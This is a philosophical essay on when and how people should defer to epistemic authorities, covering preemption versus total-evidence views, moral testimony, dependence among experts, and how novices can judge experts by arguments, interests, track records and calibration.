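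Lackey's most serious objection to preemption concerns people with bad authorities. A woman who grew up among white supremacists may judge, as conscientiously as she can but using beliefs she got from that community, that she will do better by believing what her leaders teach than by working things out herself. Zagzebski's conditions then seem to make it rational for her to accept their teachings. If she later meets people who are nothing like her leaders' descriptions of them, she apparently has to disregard that evidence, because her leaders' word has replaced her other reasons on the subject.

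Jäger replies that the problem arises only if being an authority depends on what other people believe. On his account, an authority must really be better placed to judge, and the leaders are not. He admits that this does not help with the practical problem, since the woman can't tell that they are not authorities.

Bokros cannot use this reply, because she defines an authority as anyone whom a person *judges* to be more accurate than herself on the question. She answers the more general objection that deference amounts to blind trust by distinguishing two versions of the rule. On the "narrow-scope" version, a person who judges someone to be an authority must defer to them, even if she based that judgement on their charm. On the "wide-scope" version, a rational person does not both judge someone to be an authority and refuse to defer to them. She can satisfy this version either by deferring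 or by withdrawing her judgement. Bokros adds that a person who defers on a claim sets aside her own reasons only when deciding whether to believe that claim. She can still use them to decide whether the person who made it is an authority.

The woman can therefore count her experience against her leaders' authority, and once she no longer regards them as authorities, she can use that experience to reject what they teach. This seems a good answer to Lackey, but it makes deference more like weighing, since the woman's own evidence on a question now helps decide whether she defers on it. Neither view does much for someone who has encountered only the teachings. If all her evidence came from her leaders, weighing it will probably favour them.

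Bokros also needs to say when a person should stop regarding someone as an authority. She tentatively suggests doing so when the authority makes a claim that the person previously thought less likely than having misjudged the authority. Suppose a patient is 99% sure that his doctor knows better than he does, but 99.9999% sure that he shouldn't take 4,000 pills. If the doctor tells him to take them, he should stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

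This rule looks too simple, because many true claims are unlikely beforehand. Suppose the doctor instead diagnoses a disease that only 1 in 10,000 people with the patient's symptoms have. That is much less likely than his being wrong about her, which has a 1 in 100 chance, so by this rule he should stop treating her as an authority. But he should also consider how likely a bad doctor would be to name that disease. Say the chance is 1 in 1,000, and assume for simplicity that a good doctor is always right. Before the diagnosis, the chance that she was good and he had the disease was about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that she was bad and would name it was 1 in 100,000. The odds are therefore about ten to one in her favour. If a bad doctor also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prescribing 4,000 pills, and the chance that anyone needs them is one in a million, a prescription for 4,000 pills would make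 the odds about ten to one against her.

### What your opinion adds to hers

Both views usually lead you to accept what the authority says, but they differ over whether your own evidence should still affect your confidence. The figures below are hypothetical.

In the earlier example, the authority is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 70% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of hers. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, then when you agree, her odds of 9 to 1 and yours of 7 to 3 multiply to give her answer odds of 63 to 3. When you disagree, your odds count against her answer, which leaves it with odds of 27 to 7. These odds correspond to the credences of about 0.95 and 0.79 that improved your Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084.

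Your own opinion never gives you enough reason to reject the authority's answer, so you can ignore it if you only want to know which answer to give. But it can matter when you have to act. Suppose that on each question you can accept a bet that pays £15 if her answer is right and costs you £85 if it is wrong. The bet is worth accepting only if your credence in her answer is above 0.85. If you ignore your own opinion, you will accept every bet and gain an average of £5 per question. If you use it, you will decline whenever you disagree with her, because you will still think she is probably right but your credence will be below 0.85. You will then gain an average of £6.90 per question.

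The advantage almost disappears when the authority is more reliable. If she is right 99% of the time, your credence in her answer should be 0.996 when you agree and 0.977 when you differ, and your expected Brier score improves only from 0.0099 to 0.0098. If you overestimate your own reliability, you could easily lose more accuracy than that by using your own opinion.

Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* partially defends preemption, arguing that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. These figures support that view if "disagree" means giving a different answer, but not if it includes holding a different credence, because when the two make independent mistakes, the layperson's credence should always differ from the authority's.

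### When the authority has already used your evidence

Your opinion may add nothing if the authority has already considered your evidence. Her opinion then screens yours off. In symbols, where H is the claim and E is your evidence:

P(H | her credence in H is x, and E) = x

This can happen even if you are right just as often as before. Imagine 200 questions, of which the authority gets 180 right and you get 140 right. She has used everything you know. Your answers differ from hers only because you sometimes misread the evidence, and you do so equally often whether she is right or wrong. You agree with her on 150 questions, and she is right on 135 of these. You disagree on 50, and she is right on 45. She is right 90% of the time in both cases, so your credence in her answer should be 0.9 whether or not you agree with her.

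The dependence can also be stronger. Suppose you are wrong on every question she gets wrong, and on some she gets right. Out of 100 questions, you will both be right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and only she will be right on the other 20. If you disagree, you can be certain that she is right, so disagreement should make you *more* confident in her answer.

| Authority's accuracy (yours is always 70%) | Your mistakes | Credence in her answer if you agree | Credence in her answer if you differ | Expected Brier score, ignoring your opinion | Expected Brier score, using it |
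|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent of hers | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| 99% | Independent of hers | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 90% | Screened off | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 90% | Include all of hers | 0.875 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.0875 |

You therefore can't decide what to do with your own opinion from track records alone. You also need some idea of how your mistakes are related to the authority's. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's nor always replace their own with the authority's. The table supports both parts of this claim. Lackey concludes from the claim that people should never believe preemptively, but in the table's third row it makes no difference whether they do.

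Preemptionists often accuse their critics of double counting, and Bokros argues that double counting is a mistake. Suppose an authority has a credence of 0.86 after considering your evidence, and you add the same evidence again and become more confident than she is. If that made you more accurate, she ought to raise her credence to match yours. But she has learned only that another layperson finds the evidence convincing, which is normally no reason to change her mind.

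Bokros allows for exceptions in which your agreement shows that the authority hasn't made a slip. If an accountant adds up a long column of figures in her head and you independently get the same total, both of you can be more confident, even though you used the same figures. Jäger thinks the accusation of double counting is hard to make precise. The fact that an authority believes something partly because of your evidence is a different reason from the evidence, and he doesn't see why you couldn't use both. He is right that the reasons are different, but this doesn't show that your evidence adds any support once you have taken the authority's belief into account.

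People often don't know whether an authority has considered their evidence. Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had thought of his reasons. If you think it equally likely that your opinion is independent of the authority's and that hers screens yours off, your opinion should still count, but less than if you were sure it was independent. Using the 90% and 70% from before, your credence in her answer should be about 0.93 when you agree and 0.84 when you differ.

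### When you know something the authority doesn't

Your own evidence can outweigh an authority's opinion if it is strong enough and she lacks it. Suppose a doctor who is right 90% of the time thinks that a patient is not allergic to penicillin. The patient remembers collapsing after a dose as a child, which she has never asked about. If, for illustration, such a memory is 99 times as likely in someone who is allergic as in someone who is not, the odds that she is right fall from 9:1 to 9:99, a credence of about 0.08. He should believe that he is allergic, even though she is much better than him at diagnosing allergies.

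Constantin and Grundmann would say that some claims of this kind fall outside the expert's domain. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but you look up and see only stars. Jäger objects that the claim must then also fall outside her domain if you look up and see the comet. She would lose her authority over the claim because you had confirmed it, which seems odd.

Bokros thinks that laypeople should rarely depart from an authority's view because of extra evidence. Her example is an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed. The clue seems to implicate one suspect, but the chief inspector is confident that another did it. Ideally, he should treat her like one of Elga's gurus and believe what she would believe if she had the clue. But he hasn't seen her files, and combined with what is in them, the clue might even support her view. He would do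 best to give her the clue, wait for her to reconsider, and then defer. Until then, Bokros thinks, it may be rational for him to defer to her existing opinion. The penicillin case is different because the patient can easily tell what his memory is evidence for.

### Deferring when unsure who knows best

Even when no one has extra evidence, people are rarely certain that someone else is a better judge than they are. Bokros's model of deference takes account of this. Let A be the other person's credence in a claim, S your own earlier credence, and w your credence that she is more accurate than you are on the question. Your new credence should be:

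w × A + (1 − w) × S

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.9 that a rash is an allergy, and her patient started at 0.3. If the patient is 95% sure that the doctor is the better judge, he should move to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. If he is only 70% sure, he should move to 0.72. The weight he gives her opinion is his confidence in her judgment after hearing it, so he can give it less weight if she says something absurd.

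When w is 1, the patient adopts the doctor's credence and his own makes no difference. Bokros thinks preemption is correct only in this case. For any lower value of w, the patient's earlier opinion still has some influence, as it should on the total evidence view. She thinks people can hardly ever be completely certain that someone else is the better judge, so she concludes that the total evidence view is right in the great majority of cases. She also expects w to be so close to 1 when laypeople deal with experts that the laypeople's own opinions will barely matter.

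The formula applies only when the worse-placed person has no evidence that the other lacks. If you start at 0.7 and hear 0.9 from someone who is almost certainly a better judge, the formula gives you a credence just below 0.9, but your credence should be about 0.95 if your evidence is independent of hers. The formula also assumes that her opinion tells you nothing if she is not the better judge. Read literally, it gives her opinion no weight when you are certain that the two of you are equally good. Bokros avoids this by treating an equal as someone who is as likely as not to be the better judge, which gives the two opinions equal weight.

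Bokros extends the model to several authorities. If you know which is the most accurate, you should defer to that one alone. If three are equally likely to be the most accurate, you should give each a weight of one third. She describes someone who meets the authorities in turn, adopts the first one's credence outright, and then averages it with the others' as he hears them. But Gallow's result about Al and Bert shows that he can't coherently plan to do this whichever authority he meets first, unless he is certain that they will agree. He would have to discount the first authority a little from the start, to allow for what the others might say.

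## What deference can cost even when the authority is right

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a stomach ulcer not to take ibuprofen. He believes her because she is much more likely to be right than he is, and she is right. Later he gets a headache, and a friend offers him naproxen. Ibuprofen is bad for ulcers because it weakens the stomach's protective lining, and naproxen does the same. The patient doesn't know this, so he takes the naproxen.

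His credence about ibuprofen was as accurate as the doctor's, and he would probably have done worse working it out himself. But he had no idea why she was right.

### Believing the answer and understanding it

Jäger describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a complex whole are systematically connected. He thinks a person's understanding of a topic grows as she comes to see how strong the reasons for and against a claim are. Preemption seems to hinder this, because it requires her to stop basing her belief on those reasons, including the good ones.

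Suppose a pupil knows that Australia has summer during the English winter, and concludes that the tilt of the earth's axis causes the seasons. Her teacher tells her she is right. If she now believes it only because the teacher does, her belief may be safer, but she has lost her reason for rejecting a classmate's view that summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun.

Preemption doesn't require the pupil to forget her reason, but Jäger doubts that people can still regard a reason as good once they stop basing their belief on it. This seems easier than he suggests. A student who has looked up an answer at the back of a maths book may be sure of it for that reason alone, and still work through the proof to see why it is true. She understands the answer much better afterwards, even though the proof adds little to her confidence. In the same way, the patient could take the doctor's word about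 ibuprofen and then ask why.

Philosophers disagree about whether her explanation could give him understanding. Several hold that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, argue that it can pass on both. They start from Catherine Elgin's view that understanding a subject means bringing one's beliefs, methods and standards on it into balance. People often can't do this alone, because they don't notice that their views clash, or notice but don't know which to give up. An authority can point out the clash and suggest how to resolve it, and Jäger and Malfatti think she then deserves much of the credit for the resulting understanding.

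Jäger calls someone who improves other people's grasp of the reasons bearing on a question a "Socratic authority", after Plato's Socrates, who often claimed not to know the answers to his own questions. Such a person need not know the answer, and may have no opinion for others to defer to.

Understanding also takes practice, which people can miss when they defer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding why a claim is true as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the claim from the reason for it, supply the reason when given the claim, and do both in new but similar cases. The patient failed in such a case when his friend offered him the naproxen. Hills is writing about moral claims, but her list fits medicine just as well.

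*Deferring*, a post written for the effective altruism community, argues that people who act on their own picture of a subject find out sooner where it is wrong. A trainee who always looks at the consultant's report before examining an X-ray will make few mistakes, but she may never learn to read one. She therefore has a reason not to defer while practising, though the hospital can still treat the patient according to the consultant's report. This reason applies only to subjects she wants to master. The post recommends deferring when someone just wants the conclusion, and when a beginner is starting in an established field, provided they stay curious about why the conclusion is true.

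### Moral questions

Most people would take a friend's word on whether fish feel pain, but many would hesitate to take her word on whether it is wrong to eat them. Hills uses "pure moral testimony" to mean moral claims offered without reasons, and she asks why people should hesitate to trust such testimony if they could gain knowledge by doing so.

Doubt about who is reliable on moral questions cannot fully explain why people feel they ought to think those questions through themselves, because it should make them equally doubtful of their own judgement. Hills's explanation is that moral understanding matters for how well a person acts, as well as for what she believes. She recalls Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first man's action has moral worth, because only he does the right thing for the right reasons.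 A third shopkeeper might give the right change because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but Hills thinks his action also lacks moral worth, because he isn't responding to what makes it right.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, sees a difficulty for moral realists, who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. McGrath has suggested that it seems stranger partly because there is no independent check on moral judgement. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but testing someone's moral judgement requires making moral judgements of one's own.

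*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people's inability to independently check someone else's moral judgement gives them no reason to prefer their own, since they can't independently check that either. People also accept mathematical testimony, although the only way to check it is to do more mathematics.

Sliwa thinks that the best-known examples of moral deference seem disturbing for reasons other than the deference itself. In one, Sam sees a child drowning but can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit, so he phones a friend and does as the friend says. Sam's need to ask is badly wrong, but given that need, phoning was the best thing he could do. In another example, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong and simply accepts a friend's view that it is. Sliwa objects that thoughtful people disagree about meat, so another friend, just as reliable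 in general, might have told Eleanor the opposite. Eleanor would have the same problem if she asked one art expert whether her painting was a Monet when the experts were divided.

Ordinary cases seem much less strange. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. Hills would allow them to use the friend's answer to guide their own reflection, which she distinguishes from simply believing it. Sliwa answers that perhaps they should avoid more reflection, because it gives them another chance to talk themselves into taking the money.

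Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that deferring is sometimes a duty, because people ought, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If Tom and Sara would get questions like this wrong 30% of the time and their friend only 10%, they triple that risk by relying on themselves. Enoch still finds something "fishy" about moral deference, but he doesn't think this makes it wrong.

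His argument seems decisive when someone else would suffer from a mistake. Sliwa compares worrying about moral worth in such cases to worrying whether a weak swimmer who calls on a friend to jump in and save a child gets full credit for the rescue. A person who ignored reliable advice to make her own action more admirable would be putting her moral record ahead of the people she might harm.

Hills's considered view is close to this. She compares moral understanding to temperance. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine and stop, but it doesn't follow that someone who can't stop should try to do the same. She concludes that a fully virtuous person would rarely trust pure moral testimony, but that people with poor judgement may do better to trust it than not. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony gives people only knowledge, this doesn't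 show that they would understand more by disregarding it.

Hills's argument therefore gives people a reason to seek more than a verdict. A friend who says "don't, it would be cruel" gives a reason along with her conclusion. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. Even a verdict without reasons can help. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why. Believing them may help him get better at recognising sexism himself.

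### What one has reason to believe

Palmira, in *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, finds a similar unease about deferring on questions of knowledge and evidence. In the paper's example, John, Ann and Joanie are the only people in a room, and Joanie believes there are five people in it. John asks Ann, whom he takes to be an expert on such matters, whether Joanie's belief amounts to knowledge, and he accepts her answer that it doesn't. We would naturally wonder why he asked, though we wouldn't wonder why someone asked a geographer where Saguenay was.

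Palmira sets aside cases in which Ann has some ordinary advantage. If John disliked a colleague, for example, he would be sensible to ask Ann whether he could trust what that colleague said about the new coffee machine. In the room, though, John and Ann have the same evidence and the same concepts, and they think equally clearly. Palmira concludes that Ann is John's peer rather than an expert compared with him, and that deferring completely to a peer is irrational. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease about moral deference in the same way.

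If this explanation is right, the unease is no reason not to defer to someone who really does know better, because the troubling cases don't involve such a person. For instance, it does not seem odd to ask a statistician whether a small drug trial justifies believing that the drug works. Palmira could say that the statistician's advantage lies in her statistical concepts, which would make this one of the cases he does not find suspicious.

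### Answering for one's own beliefs

Someone who takes every belief from others may seem to lack epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, by Matheson and Lougheed, quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal of autonomy, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and relies only on what she has found out for herself. Fricker considers this ideal unrealistic for human beings. Such a person could not even know her own date of birth. Hardwig said that if he pursued autonomy on every subject, his beliefs would be crude, untested and therefore irrational. According to *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Hardwig was right about that way of life but wrong to call it autonomy.

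A more modest aim is to be able to defend what one believes. The patient with the ulcer can do this up to a point. If someone asks why he avoids ibuprofen, he can say that his doctor told him to and that she has treated ulcers for twenty years. But he can't answer an objection to her advice, just as Lackey's oncologist couldn't explain the diagnosis she passed on. If a second doctor tells him that ibuprofen is safe when taken with another tablet, he can't judge whether the first doctor would agree.

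He can reduce this drawback by asking questions, but he can't remove it on every subject, because nobody has time to learn the grounds for everything they believe. He can still control whom he trusts, on which subjects, and when to stop. Maria, in Sliwa's example, has lost that control. She has no self-confidence and defers to her husband in all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks the problem is that Maria has handed over her decisions and nearly given up her agency. It would be just as troubling if her husband chose her clothes and meals. This is a strong reason not to defer to one person about everything, but a weak one against deferring to a doctor about an ulcer.

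### Ten opinions from two people

Deference can also harm people other than the one who defers. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question. If they all judged for themselves, the first would be right 80% of the time and each of the others 70% of the time, and their mistakes would be independent. Instead, the next eight copy the first person's answer, and only the tenth judges for himself.

Each copier's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the majority now always gives the first person's answer, so it is also right 80% of the time. If all ten had judged for themselves, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties.

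The copying also misleads anyone who counts the answers. Suppose the first person says yes, the eight copy her, and the tenth says no. A reader who starts with even odds and thinks all ten judged independently will multiply odds of 4 to 1 for the first person, 7 to 3 for each of the eight, and 3 to 7 for the tenth. That gives odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of yes, or a credence above 0.999. Only two people judged the question independently, so the odds should be 4/1 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, which is a credence of about 0.63.

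The reader would learn more if the copiers had given their own opinions. Suppose three of them were inclined to say yes and five to say no. If each of the five knew only the first person's opinion besides his own, he was right to switch, because her yes and his no together give odds of 12 to 7 in favour of yes. But six of the ten people independently thought the answer was no, and someone who knew this would have a credence in yes of only about 0.24.

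| What the reader knows or assumes | Credence in yes |
|---|---|
| Assumes that all ten judged separately | Above 0.999 |
| Knows that eight copied the first | 0.63 |
| Knows what all ten thought on their own | 0.24 |

The copiers can keep deferring and still prevent this by each reporting two opinions. One is an independent impression, which is what a person thinks leaving aside others' opinions. The other is an all-things-considered view, which takes those opinions into account. One of the five could say, "It looks like no to me, but she is better at this than I am, so I'd bet on yes." The reader should use his independent impression when counting opinions, even though he should bet according to his all-things-considered view.

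*Deferring* describes further problems when people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Those at the end of the chain have little chance to question the person who first formed the view, and if she changes her mind, they may not hear of it for some time. The post says people can't do without such chains, but recommends that they say openly when they are deferring, and especially that they tell the person they defer to. It treats a whole group relying on one expert report as less of a problem, because everyone can see there is only one source.

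The person at the start of the chain may also stop learning if everyone around her keeps quiet about their doubts, since she will then have few reasons from others to consider, however open-minded she is. Jäger reports Sarah Wright's argument that preemption would also make an authority closed-minded, by encouraging her to let her own belief replace any reasons that other people offered her. This doesn't quite follow, because preemption is a rule for people who defer, and on Jäger's account nobody is an authority for herself.

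Reporting independent impressions works only if people have them. Someone who deferred at once may have no impression to report, and someone who has already heard the expert's answer may find it hard to tell what he would have thought without it. Writing down an answer before hearing anyone else's helps, but it takes time and isn't worth the trouble for most questions. A commenter on *Deferring* suggests dividing the labour, so that people who make important decisions use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions, while experts whose views others will rely on are slow to change them merely because other experts disagree.

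## How a non-expert can tell whom to defer to

The patient with the ulcer was right to believe his doctor, but first he had to judge that she was worth believing. He knew no medicine, so he couldn't do this by testing her medical knowledge. Plato's *Charmides* raises the same problem when Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a listener who lacks an expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think she has good ones. He imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and doesn't trust any opinion of his own on the subject. The novice might consider their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, what interests or biases they have, and how often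 they have been right before.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but he can notice whether the expert answers an opponent's points. Suppose two engineers are arguing about whether a bridge is safe, and one replies to every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some sign that the first engineer knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks well-prepared debaters will always outshine real experts who lack their skill in debate. A novice may do better to look for contradictions or mistakes about other subjects. Grundmann also lets laypeople count these against an authority.

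Degrees, licences and professional posts show that other experts have approved of someone, but a novice then needs a reason to trust those experts. Ward points out that forensic scientists may certify one another and appear to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested the key assumptions of their field. In long public disputes, people on both sides often have good credentials.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. In a 1999 study that Goldman cites, Friedberg and colleagues compared reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who expects 95% of company-sponsored reports to reach no unfavourable conclusion can learn little from one that reaches none. If she thought beforehand that a drug was 60% likely to be worth using, such a report can raise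 her credence to at most 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. The same result from a non-profit could raise it as high as 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97.

These figures don't show that the companies' reports were wrong, since companies may sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. An expert with no financial interest can also be biased. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If a whole field shares a bias, comparing its members won't reveal it.

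### Counting the experts who agree

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam and finds that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad have another. If the student saw Chad copy from Beth, Chad's answer adds nothing to hers, just as the eight copiers' answers added nothing to the first person's.

Goldman gives a proof of this. Let H be a claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert believes it too. Learning both facts multiplies the odds in favour of H by:

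[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X & H) / P(Y | X & not H)]

The first fraction is the effect of learning X alone. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so neither his agreement nor that of any further followers changes anything. The result is the same if he follows her only 80% of the time, as long as he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

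A second expert's agreement is further evidence if he would have caught some of the first expert's mistakes. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that one doctor's diagnosis is correct, and a second doctor agrees with 95% of her correct diagnoses but only 50% of her mistaken ones. He is 1.9 times as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong (0.95/0.5), so his agreement raises the odds to about 17 to 1.

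Lackey objects that people seldom copy so blindly. If Chad checked that Beth was good at logic before copying her, his copying is some evidence that she is. Barnett can allow for this, because on his account a second opinion adds nothing only if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. The algebra is sound for followers who copy true and false opinions alike, but it doesn't show how many real followers do that.

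Opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people tell it by how they strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions are all reporting one method's result. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) argues that no purely formal proof can show that more independent experts are more reliable. Wright thinks independence helps because people with different skills and knowledge can find different faults in a hypothesis.

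A novice may struggle to tell how independent experts are of one another. Scientists have to rely on one another's results, and Levy thinks only someone who knows a field can tell whether its members do so too much. People who reject the consensus on climate change often dismiss it as groupthink, and a novice can't easily show they are wrong.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an astronomer's answers without being an astronomer, because a question that is too hard for him today may be easy later. For example, few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one.

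Some successes are very unlikely to happen by luck. A person who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right, and about the same chance of picking the one medicine in a thousand that cures a disease. But if 1,000 people guess the answers to ten such questions, one of them will probably get all ten right. A short perfect record is therefore weak evidence of expertise if someone has picked it out from a large number of records.

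It takes a long record to tell a good judge from a slightly better one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and each answers 100 equally hard questions. Their expected scores are 90 and 80. Chance typically moves the first score by about √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 and the second by about √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. If their mistakes are independent, chance moves the gap between the scores by about √(3² + 4²) = 5. The expected gap of 10 is twice that, and the better judge will come out ahead about 97% of the time. With 25 questions each, that falls to about 79%, and with ten, to about 62%. Separating Jäger's 80% and 78% judges as reliably as in the 100-question case would take about 3,300 questions each.

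A track record can also mislead because questions differ in difficulty. A forecaster in a desert can be right nearly every day by predicting no rain, while a leading scientist may have a poor record because she attempts only the hardest problems.

When experts give probabilities, a novice can also check their calibration, for example whether what they call 70% likely happens 70% of the time. But a calibrated forecaster can be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knows the town's climate could say the same.

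Suppose a second forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest, and she is calibrated too. Both forecasters imply rain on 30% of days, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, but only the second helps people decide when to take an umbrella. The second forecaster also has a better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.21. If she rounded her figures to 100% and 0%, she would no longer be calibrated, but her score would be 0.10, still far better than the first forecaster's. A novice should therefore ask how much an expert's forecasts vary with what happens, as well as whether they are calibrated.

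Following the best records too early can make a whole community less accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once and updated imperfectly on the result. They also gave some weight to the average opinion of the colleagues who had so far predicted the tosses best. They ended up less accurate than scientists who used only their own tosses.

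The simulated scientists who led early were often just lucky, and their errors spread. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that no one could tell from the records who was more accurate. The scientists were much more accurate when they listened to no one until the 51st round. They gave a record of a few tosses as much weight as a long one, which sensible people might not do. Even so, a layperson who trusts whichever scientist other scientists most admire may be relying on early luck.

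### When nobody can check the answer

The main limit of track records is that they exist only for questions whose answers someone has been able to check. In Levy's example, if a car brakes well after a mechanic has replaced the pads, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The owner has to assume that a mechanic who fits pads well is also competent and honest in judging whether they need replacing.

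This assumption is more reasonable when the expert uses the same method for both kinds of question. An astronomer predicts an eclipse a century away in much the same way as next year's. It also helps if some of the expert's old answers have since become checkable. Suppose a historian has spent years dating letters by their handwriting, and somebody finds a register that gives the true dates. Comparing her dates with the register shows how accurate she was when she didn't expect anyone to check.

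A random sample is even better, when one is possible. A hospital that biopsies only suspicious growths learns little about how often its radiologist is right when she calls a growth harmless. If it also biopsied a random sample of the growths she called harmless, her accuracy on those would be good evidence of her accuracy on the rest.

Goldman suggests extending trust from experts with proven records to the people they train. This also assumes that skill carries over, here from teacher to pupil, but some experts teach better than others. On some questions, non-experts have little evidence of any kind about whom to trust. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, so it would be hard to judge economists even by their past predictions about it.

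### Expert witnesses in court

Jurors and judges have to assess experts with little chance to investigate them. As Goldman says, a juror can't look up a witness's track record. The witness can supply some of it, for example by reporting that she matched 99% of fingerprints correctly in a test.

In the Scottish case *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*, which Ward discusses, homeowners claimed that blasting for a sewer had cracked their houses. An engineer testified for the defence that, according to a formula from published research, Mr Davie's bungalow was too far away for the blasting to have damaged it. No other expert contradicted him. But the cracks had appeared at the time of the blasting, and the judge found that the blasting had probably caused them. The defendants appealed, arguing that the judge was not entitled to reject the expert's evidence.

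They lost. Lord Cooper said experts must give the court the means to test their conclusions, so that it can form its own judgement. Apparently only one relevant experiment had tested the formula, and the judge thought the building in it was probably sturdier than a bungalow, so he had good reason to doubt that the result carried over.

The judge could not have worked out the formula himself, so he had to take it from the engineer, but he weighed the engineer's conclusion against the timing of the cracks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer's evidence made the odds 9 to 1 that the blasting was harmless, and that the cracks were 20 times as likely to appear when they did if the blasting caused them as if it didn't. The odds then become 20 to 9 that the blasting caused them, a probability of about 0.69. That is enough in a civil case, where a claim has to be more probable than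 not.

The criminal standard of proof gives jurors another reason not to adopt an expert's conclusion outright. An expert who is right 70% of the time is a better guide than a juror who can only guess, but the juror can't be sure of guilt on the expert's word alone. Ward thinks jurors may be tempted to adopt an expert's certainty because it is painful to acquit someone they believe is probably guilty.

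Jurors who weigh the evidence for themselves must still avoid counting it twice. In *R v Weighman*, a forensic scientist said that a CCTV image gave "strong support" for identifying the defendant. The Court of Appeal found this sufficient when combined with the jurors' ability to look at the images themselves. Ward objects that the scientist had already taken into account the facial features the jurors were looking at, so looking might help them understand her evidence but gave them no additional evidence.

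### When two apparent authorities conflict

Suppose two surveyors inspect a house, and one says it has serious damp while the other says it doesn't. Each claims to be right 95% of the time. If the buyer learns that they disagreed about 30 of the last 100 houses they both inspected, he knows they made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they can't both be right 95% of the time. He can work this out without knowing anything about damp.

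If one has the better record, the buyer should lean towards that surveyor, but not all the way. Suppose the first surveyor is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, their mistakes are independent, and the buyer had no view beforehand. The odds in favour of the first are then 9 to 4, a credence of about 0.69. If nothing distinguishes the surveyors, their opinions cancel out, and the buyer should go back to what he thought before he heard either, perhaps from knowing how many houses in the street are damp. (As Gallow's result shows, he can't plan to match each surveyor separately and also split the difference whenever they disagree.)

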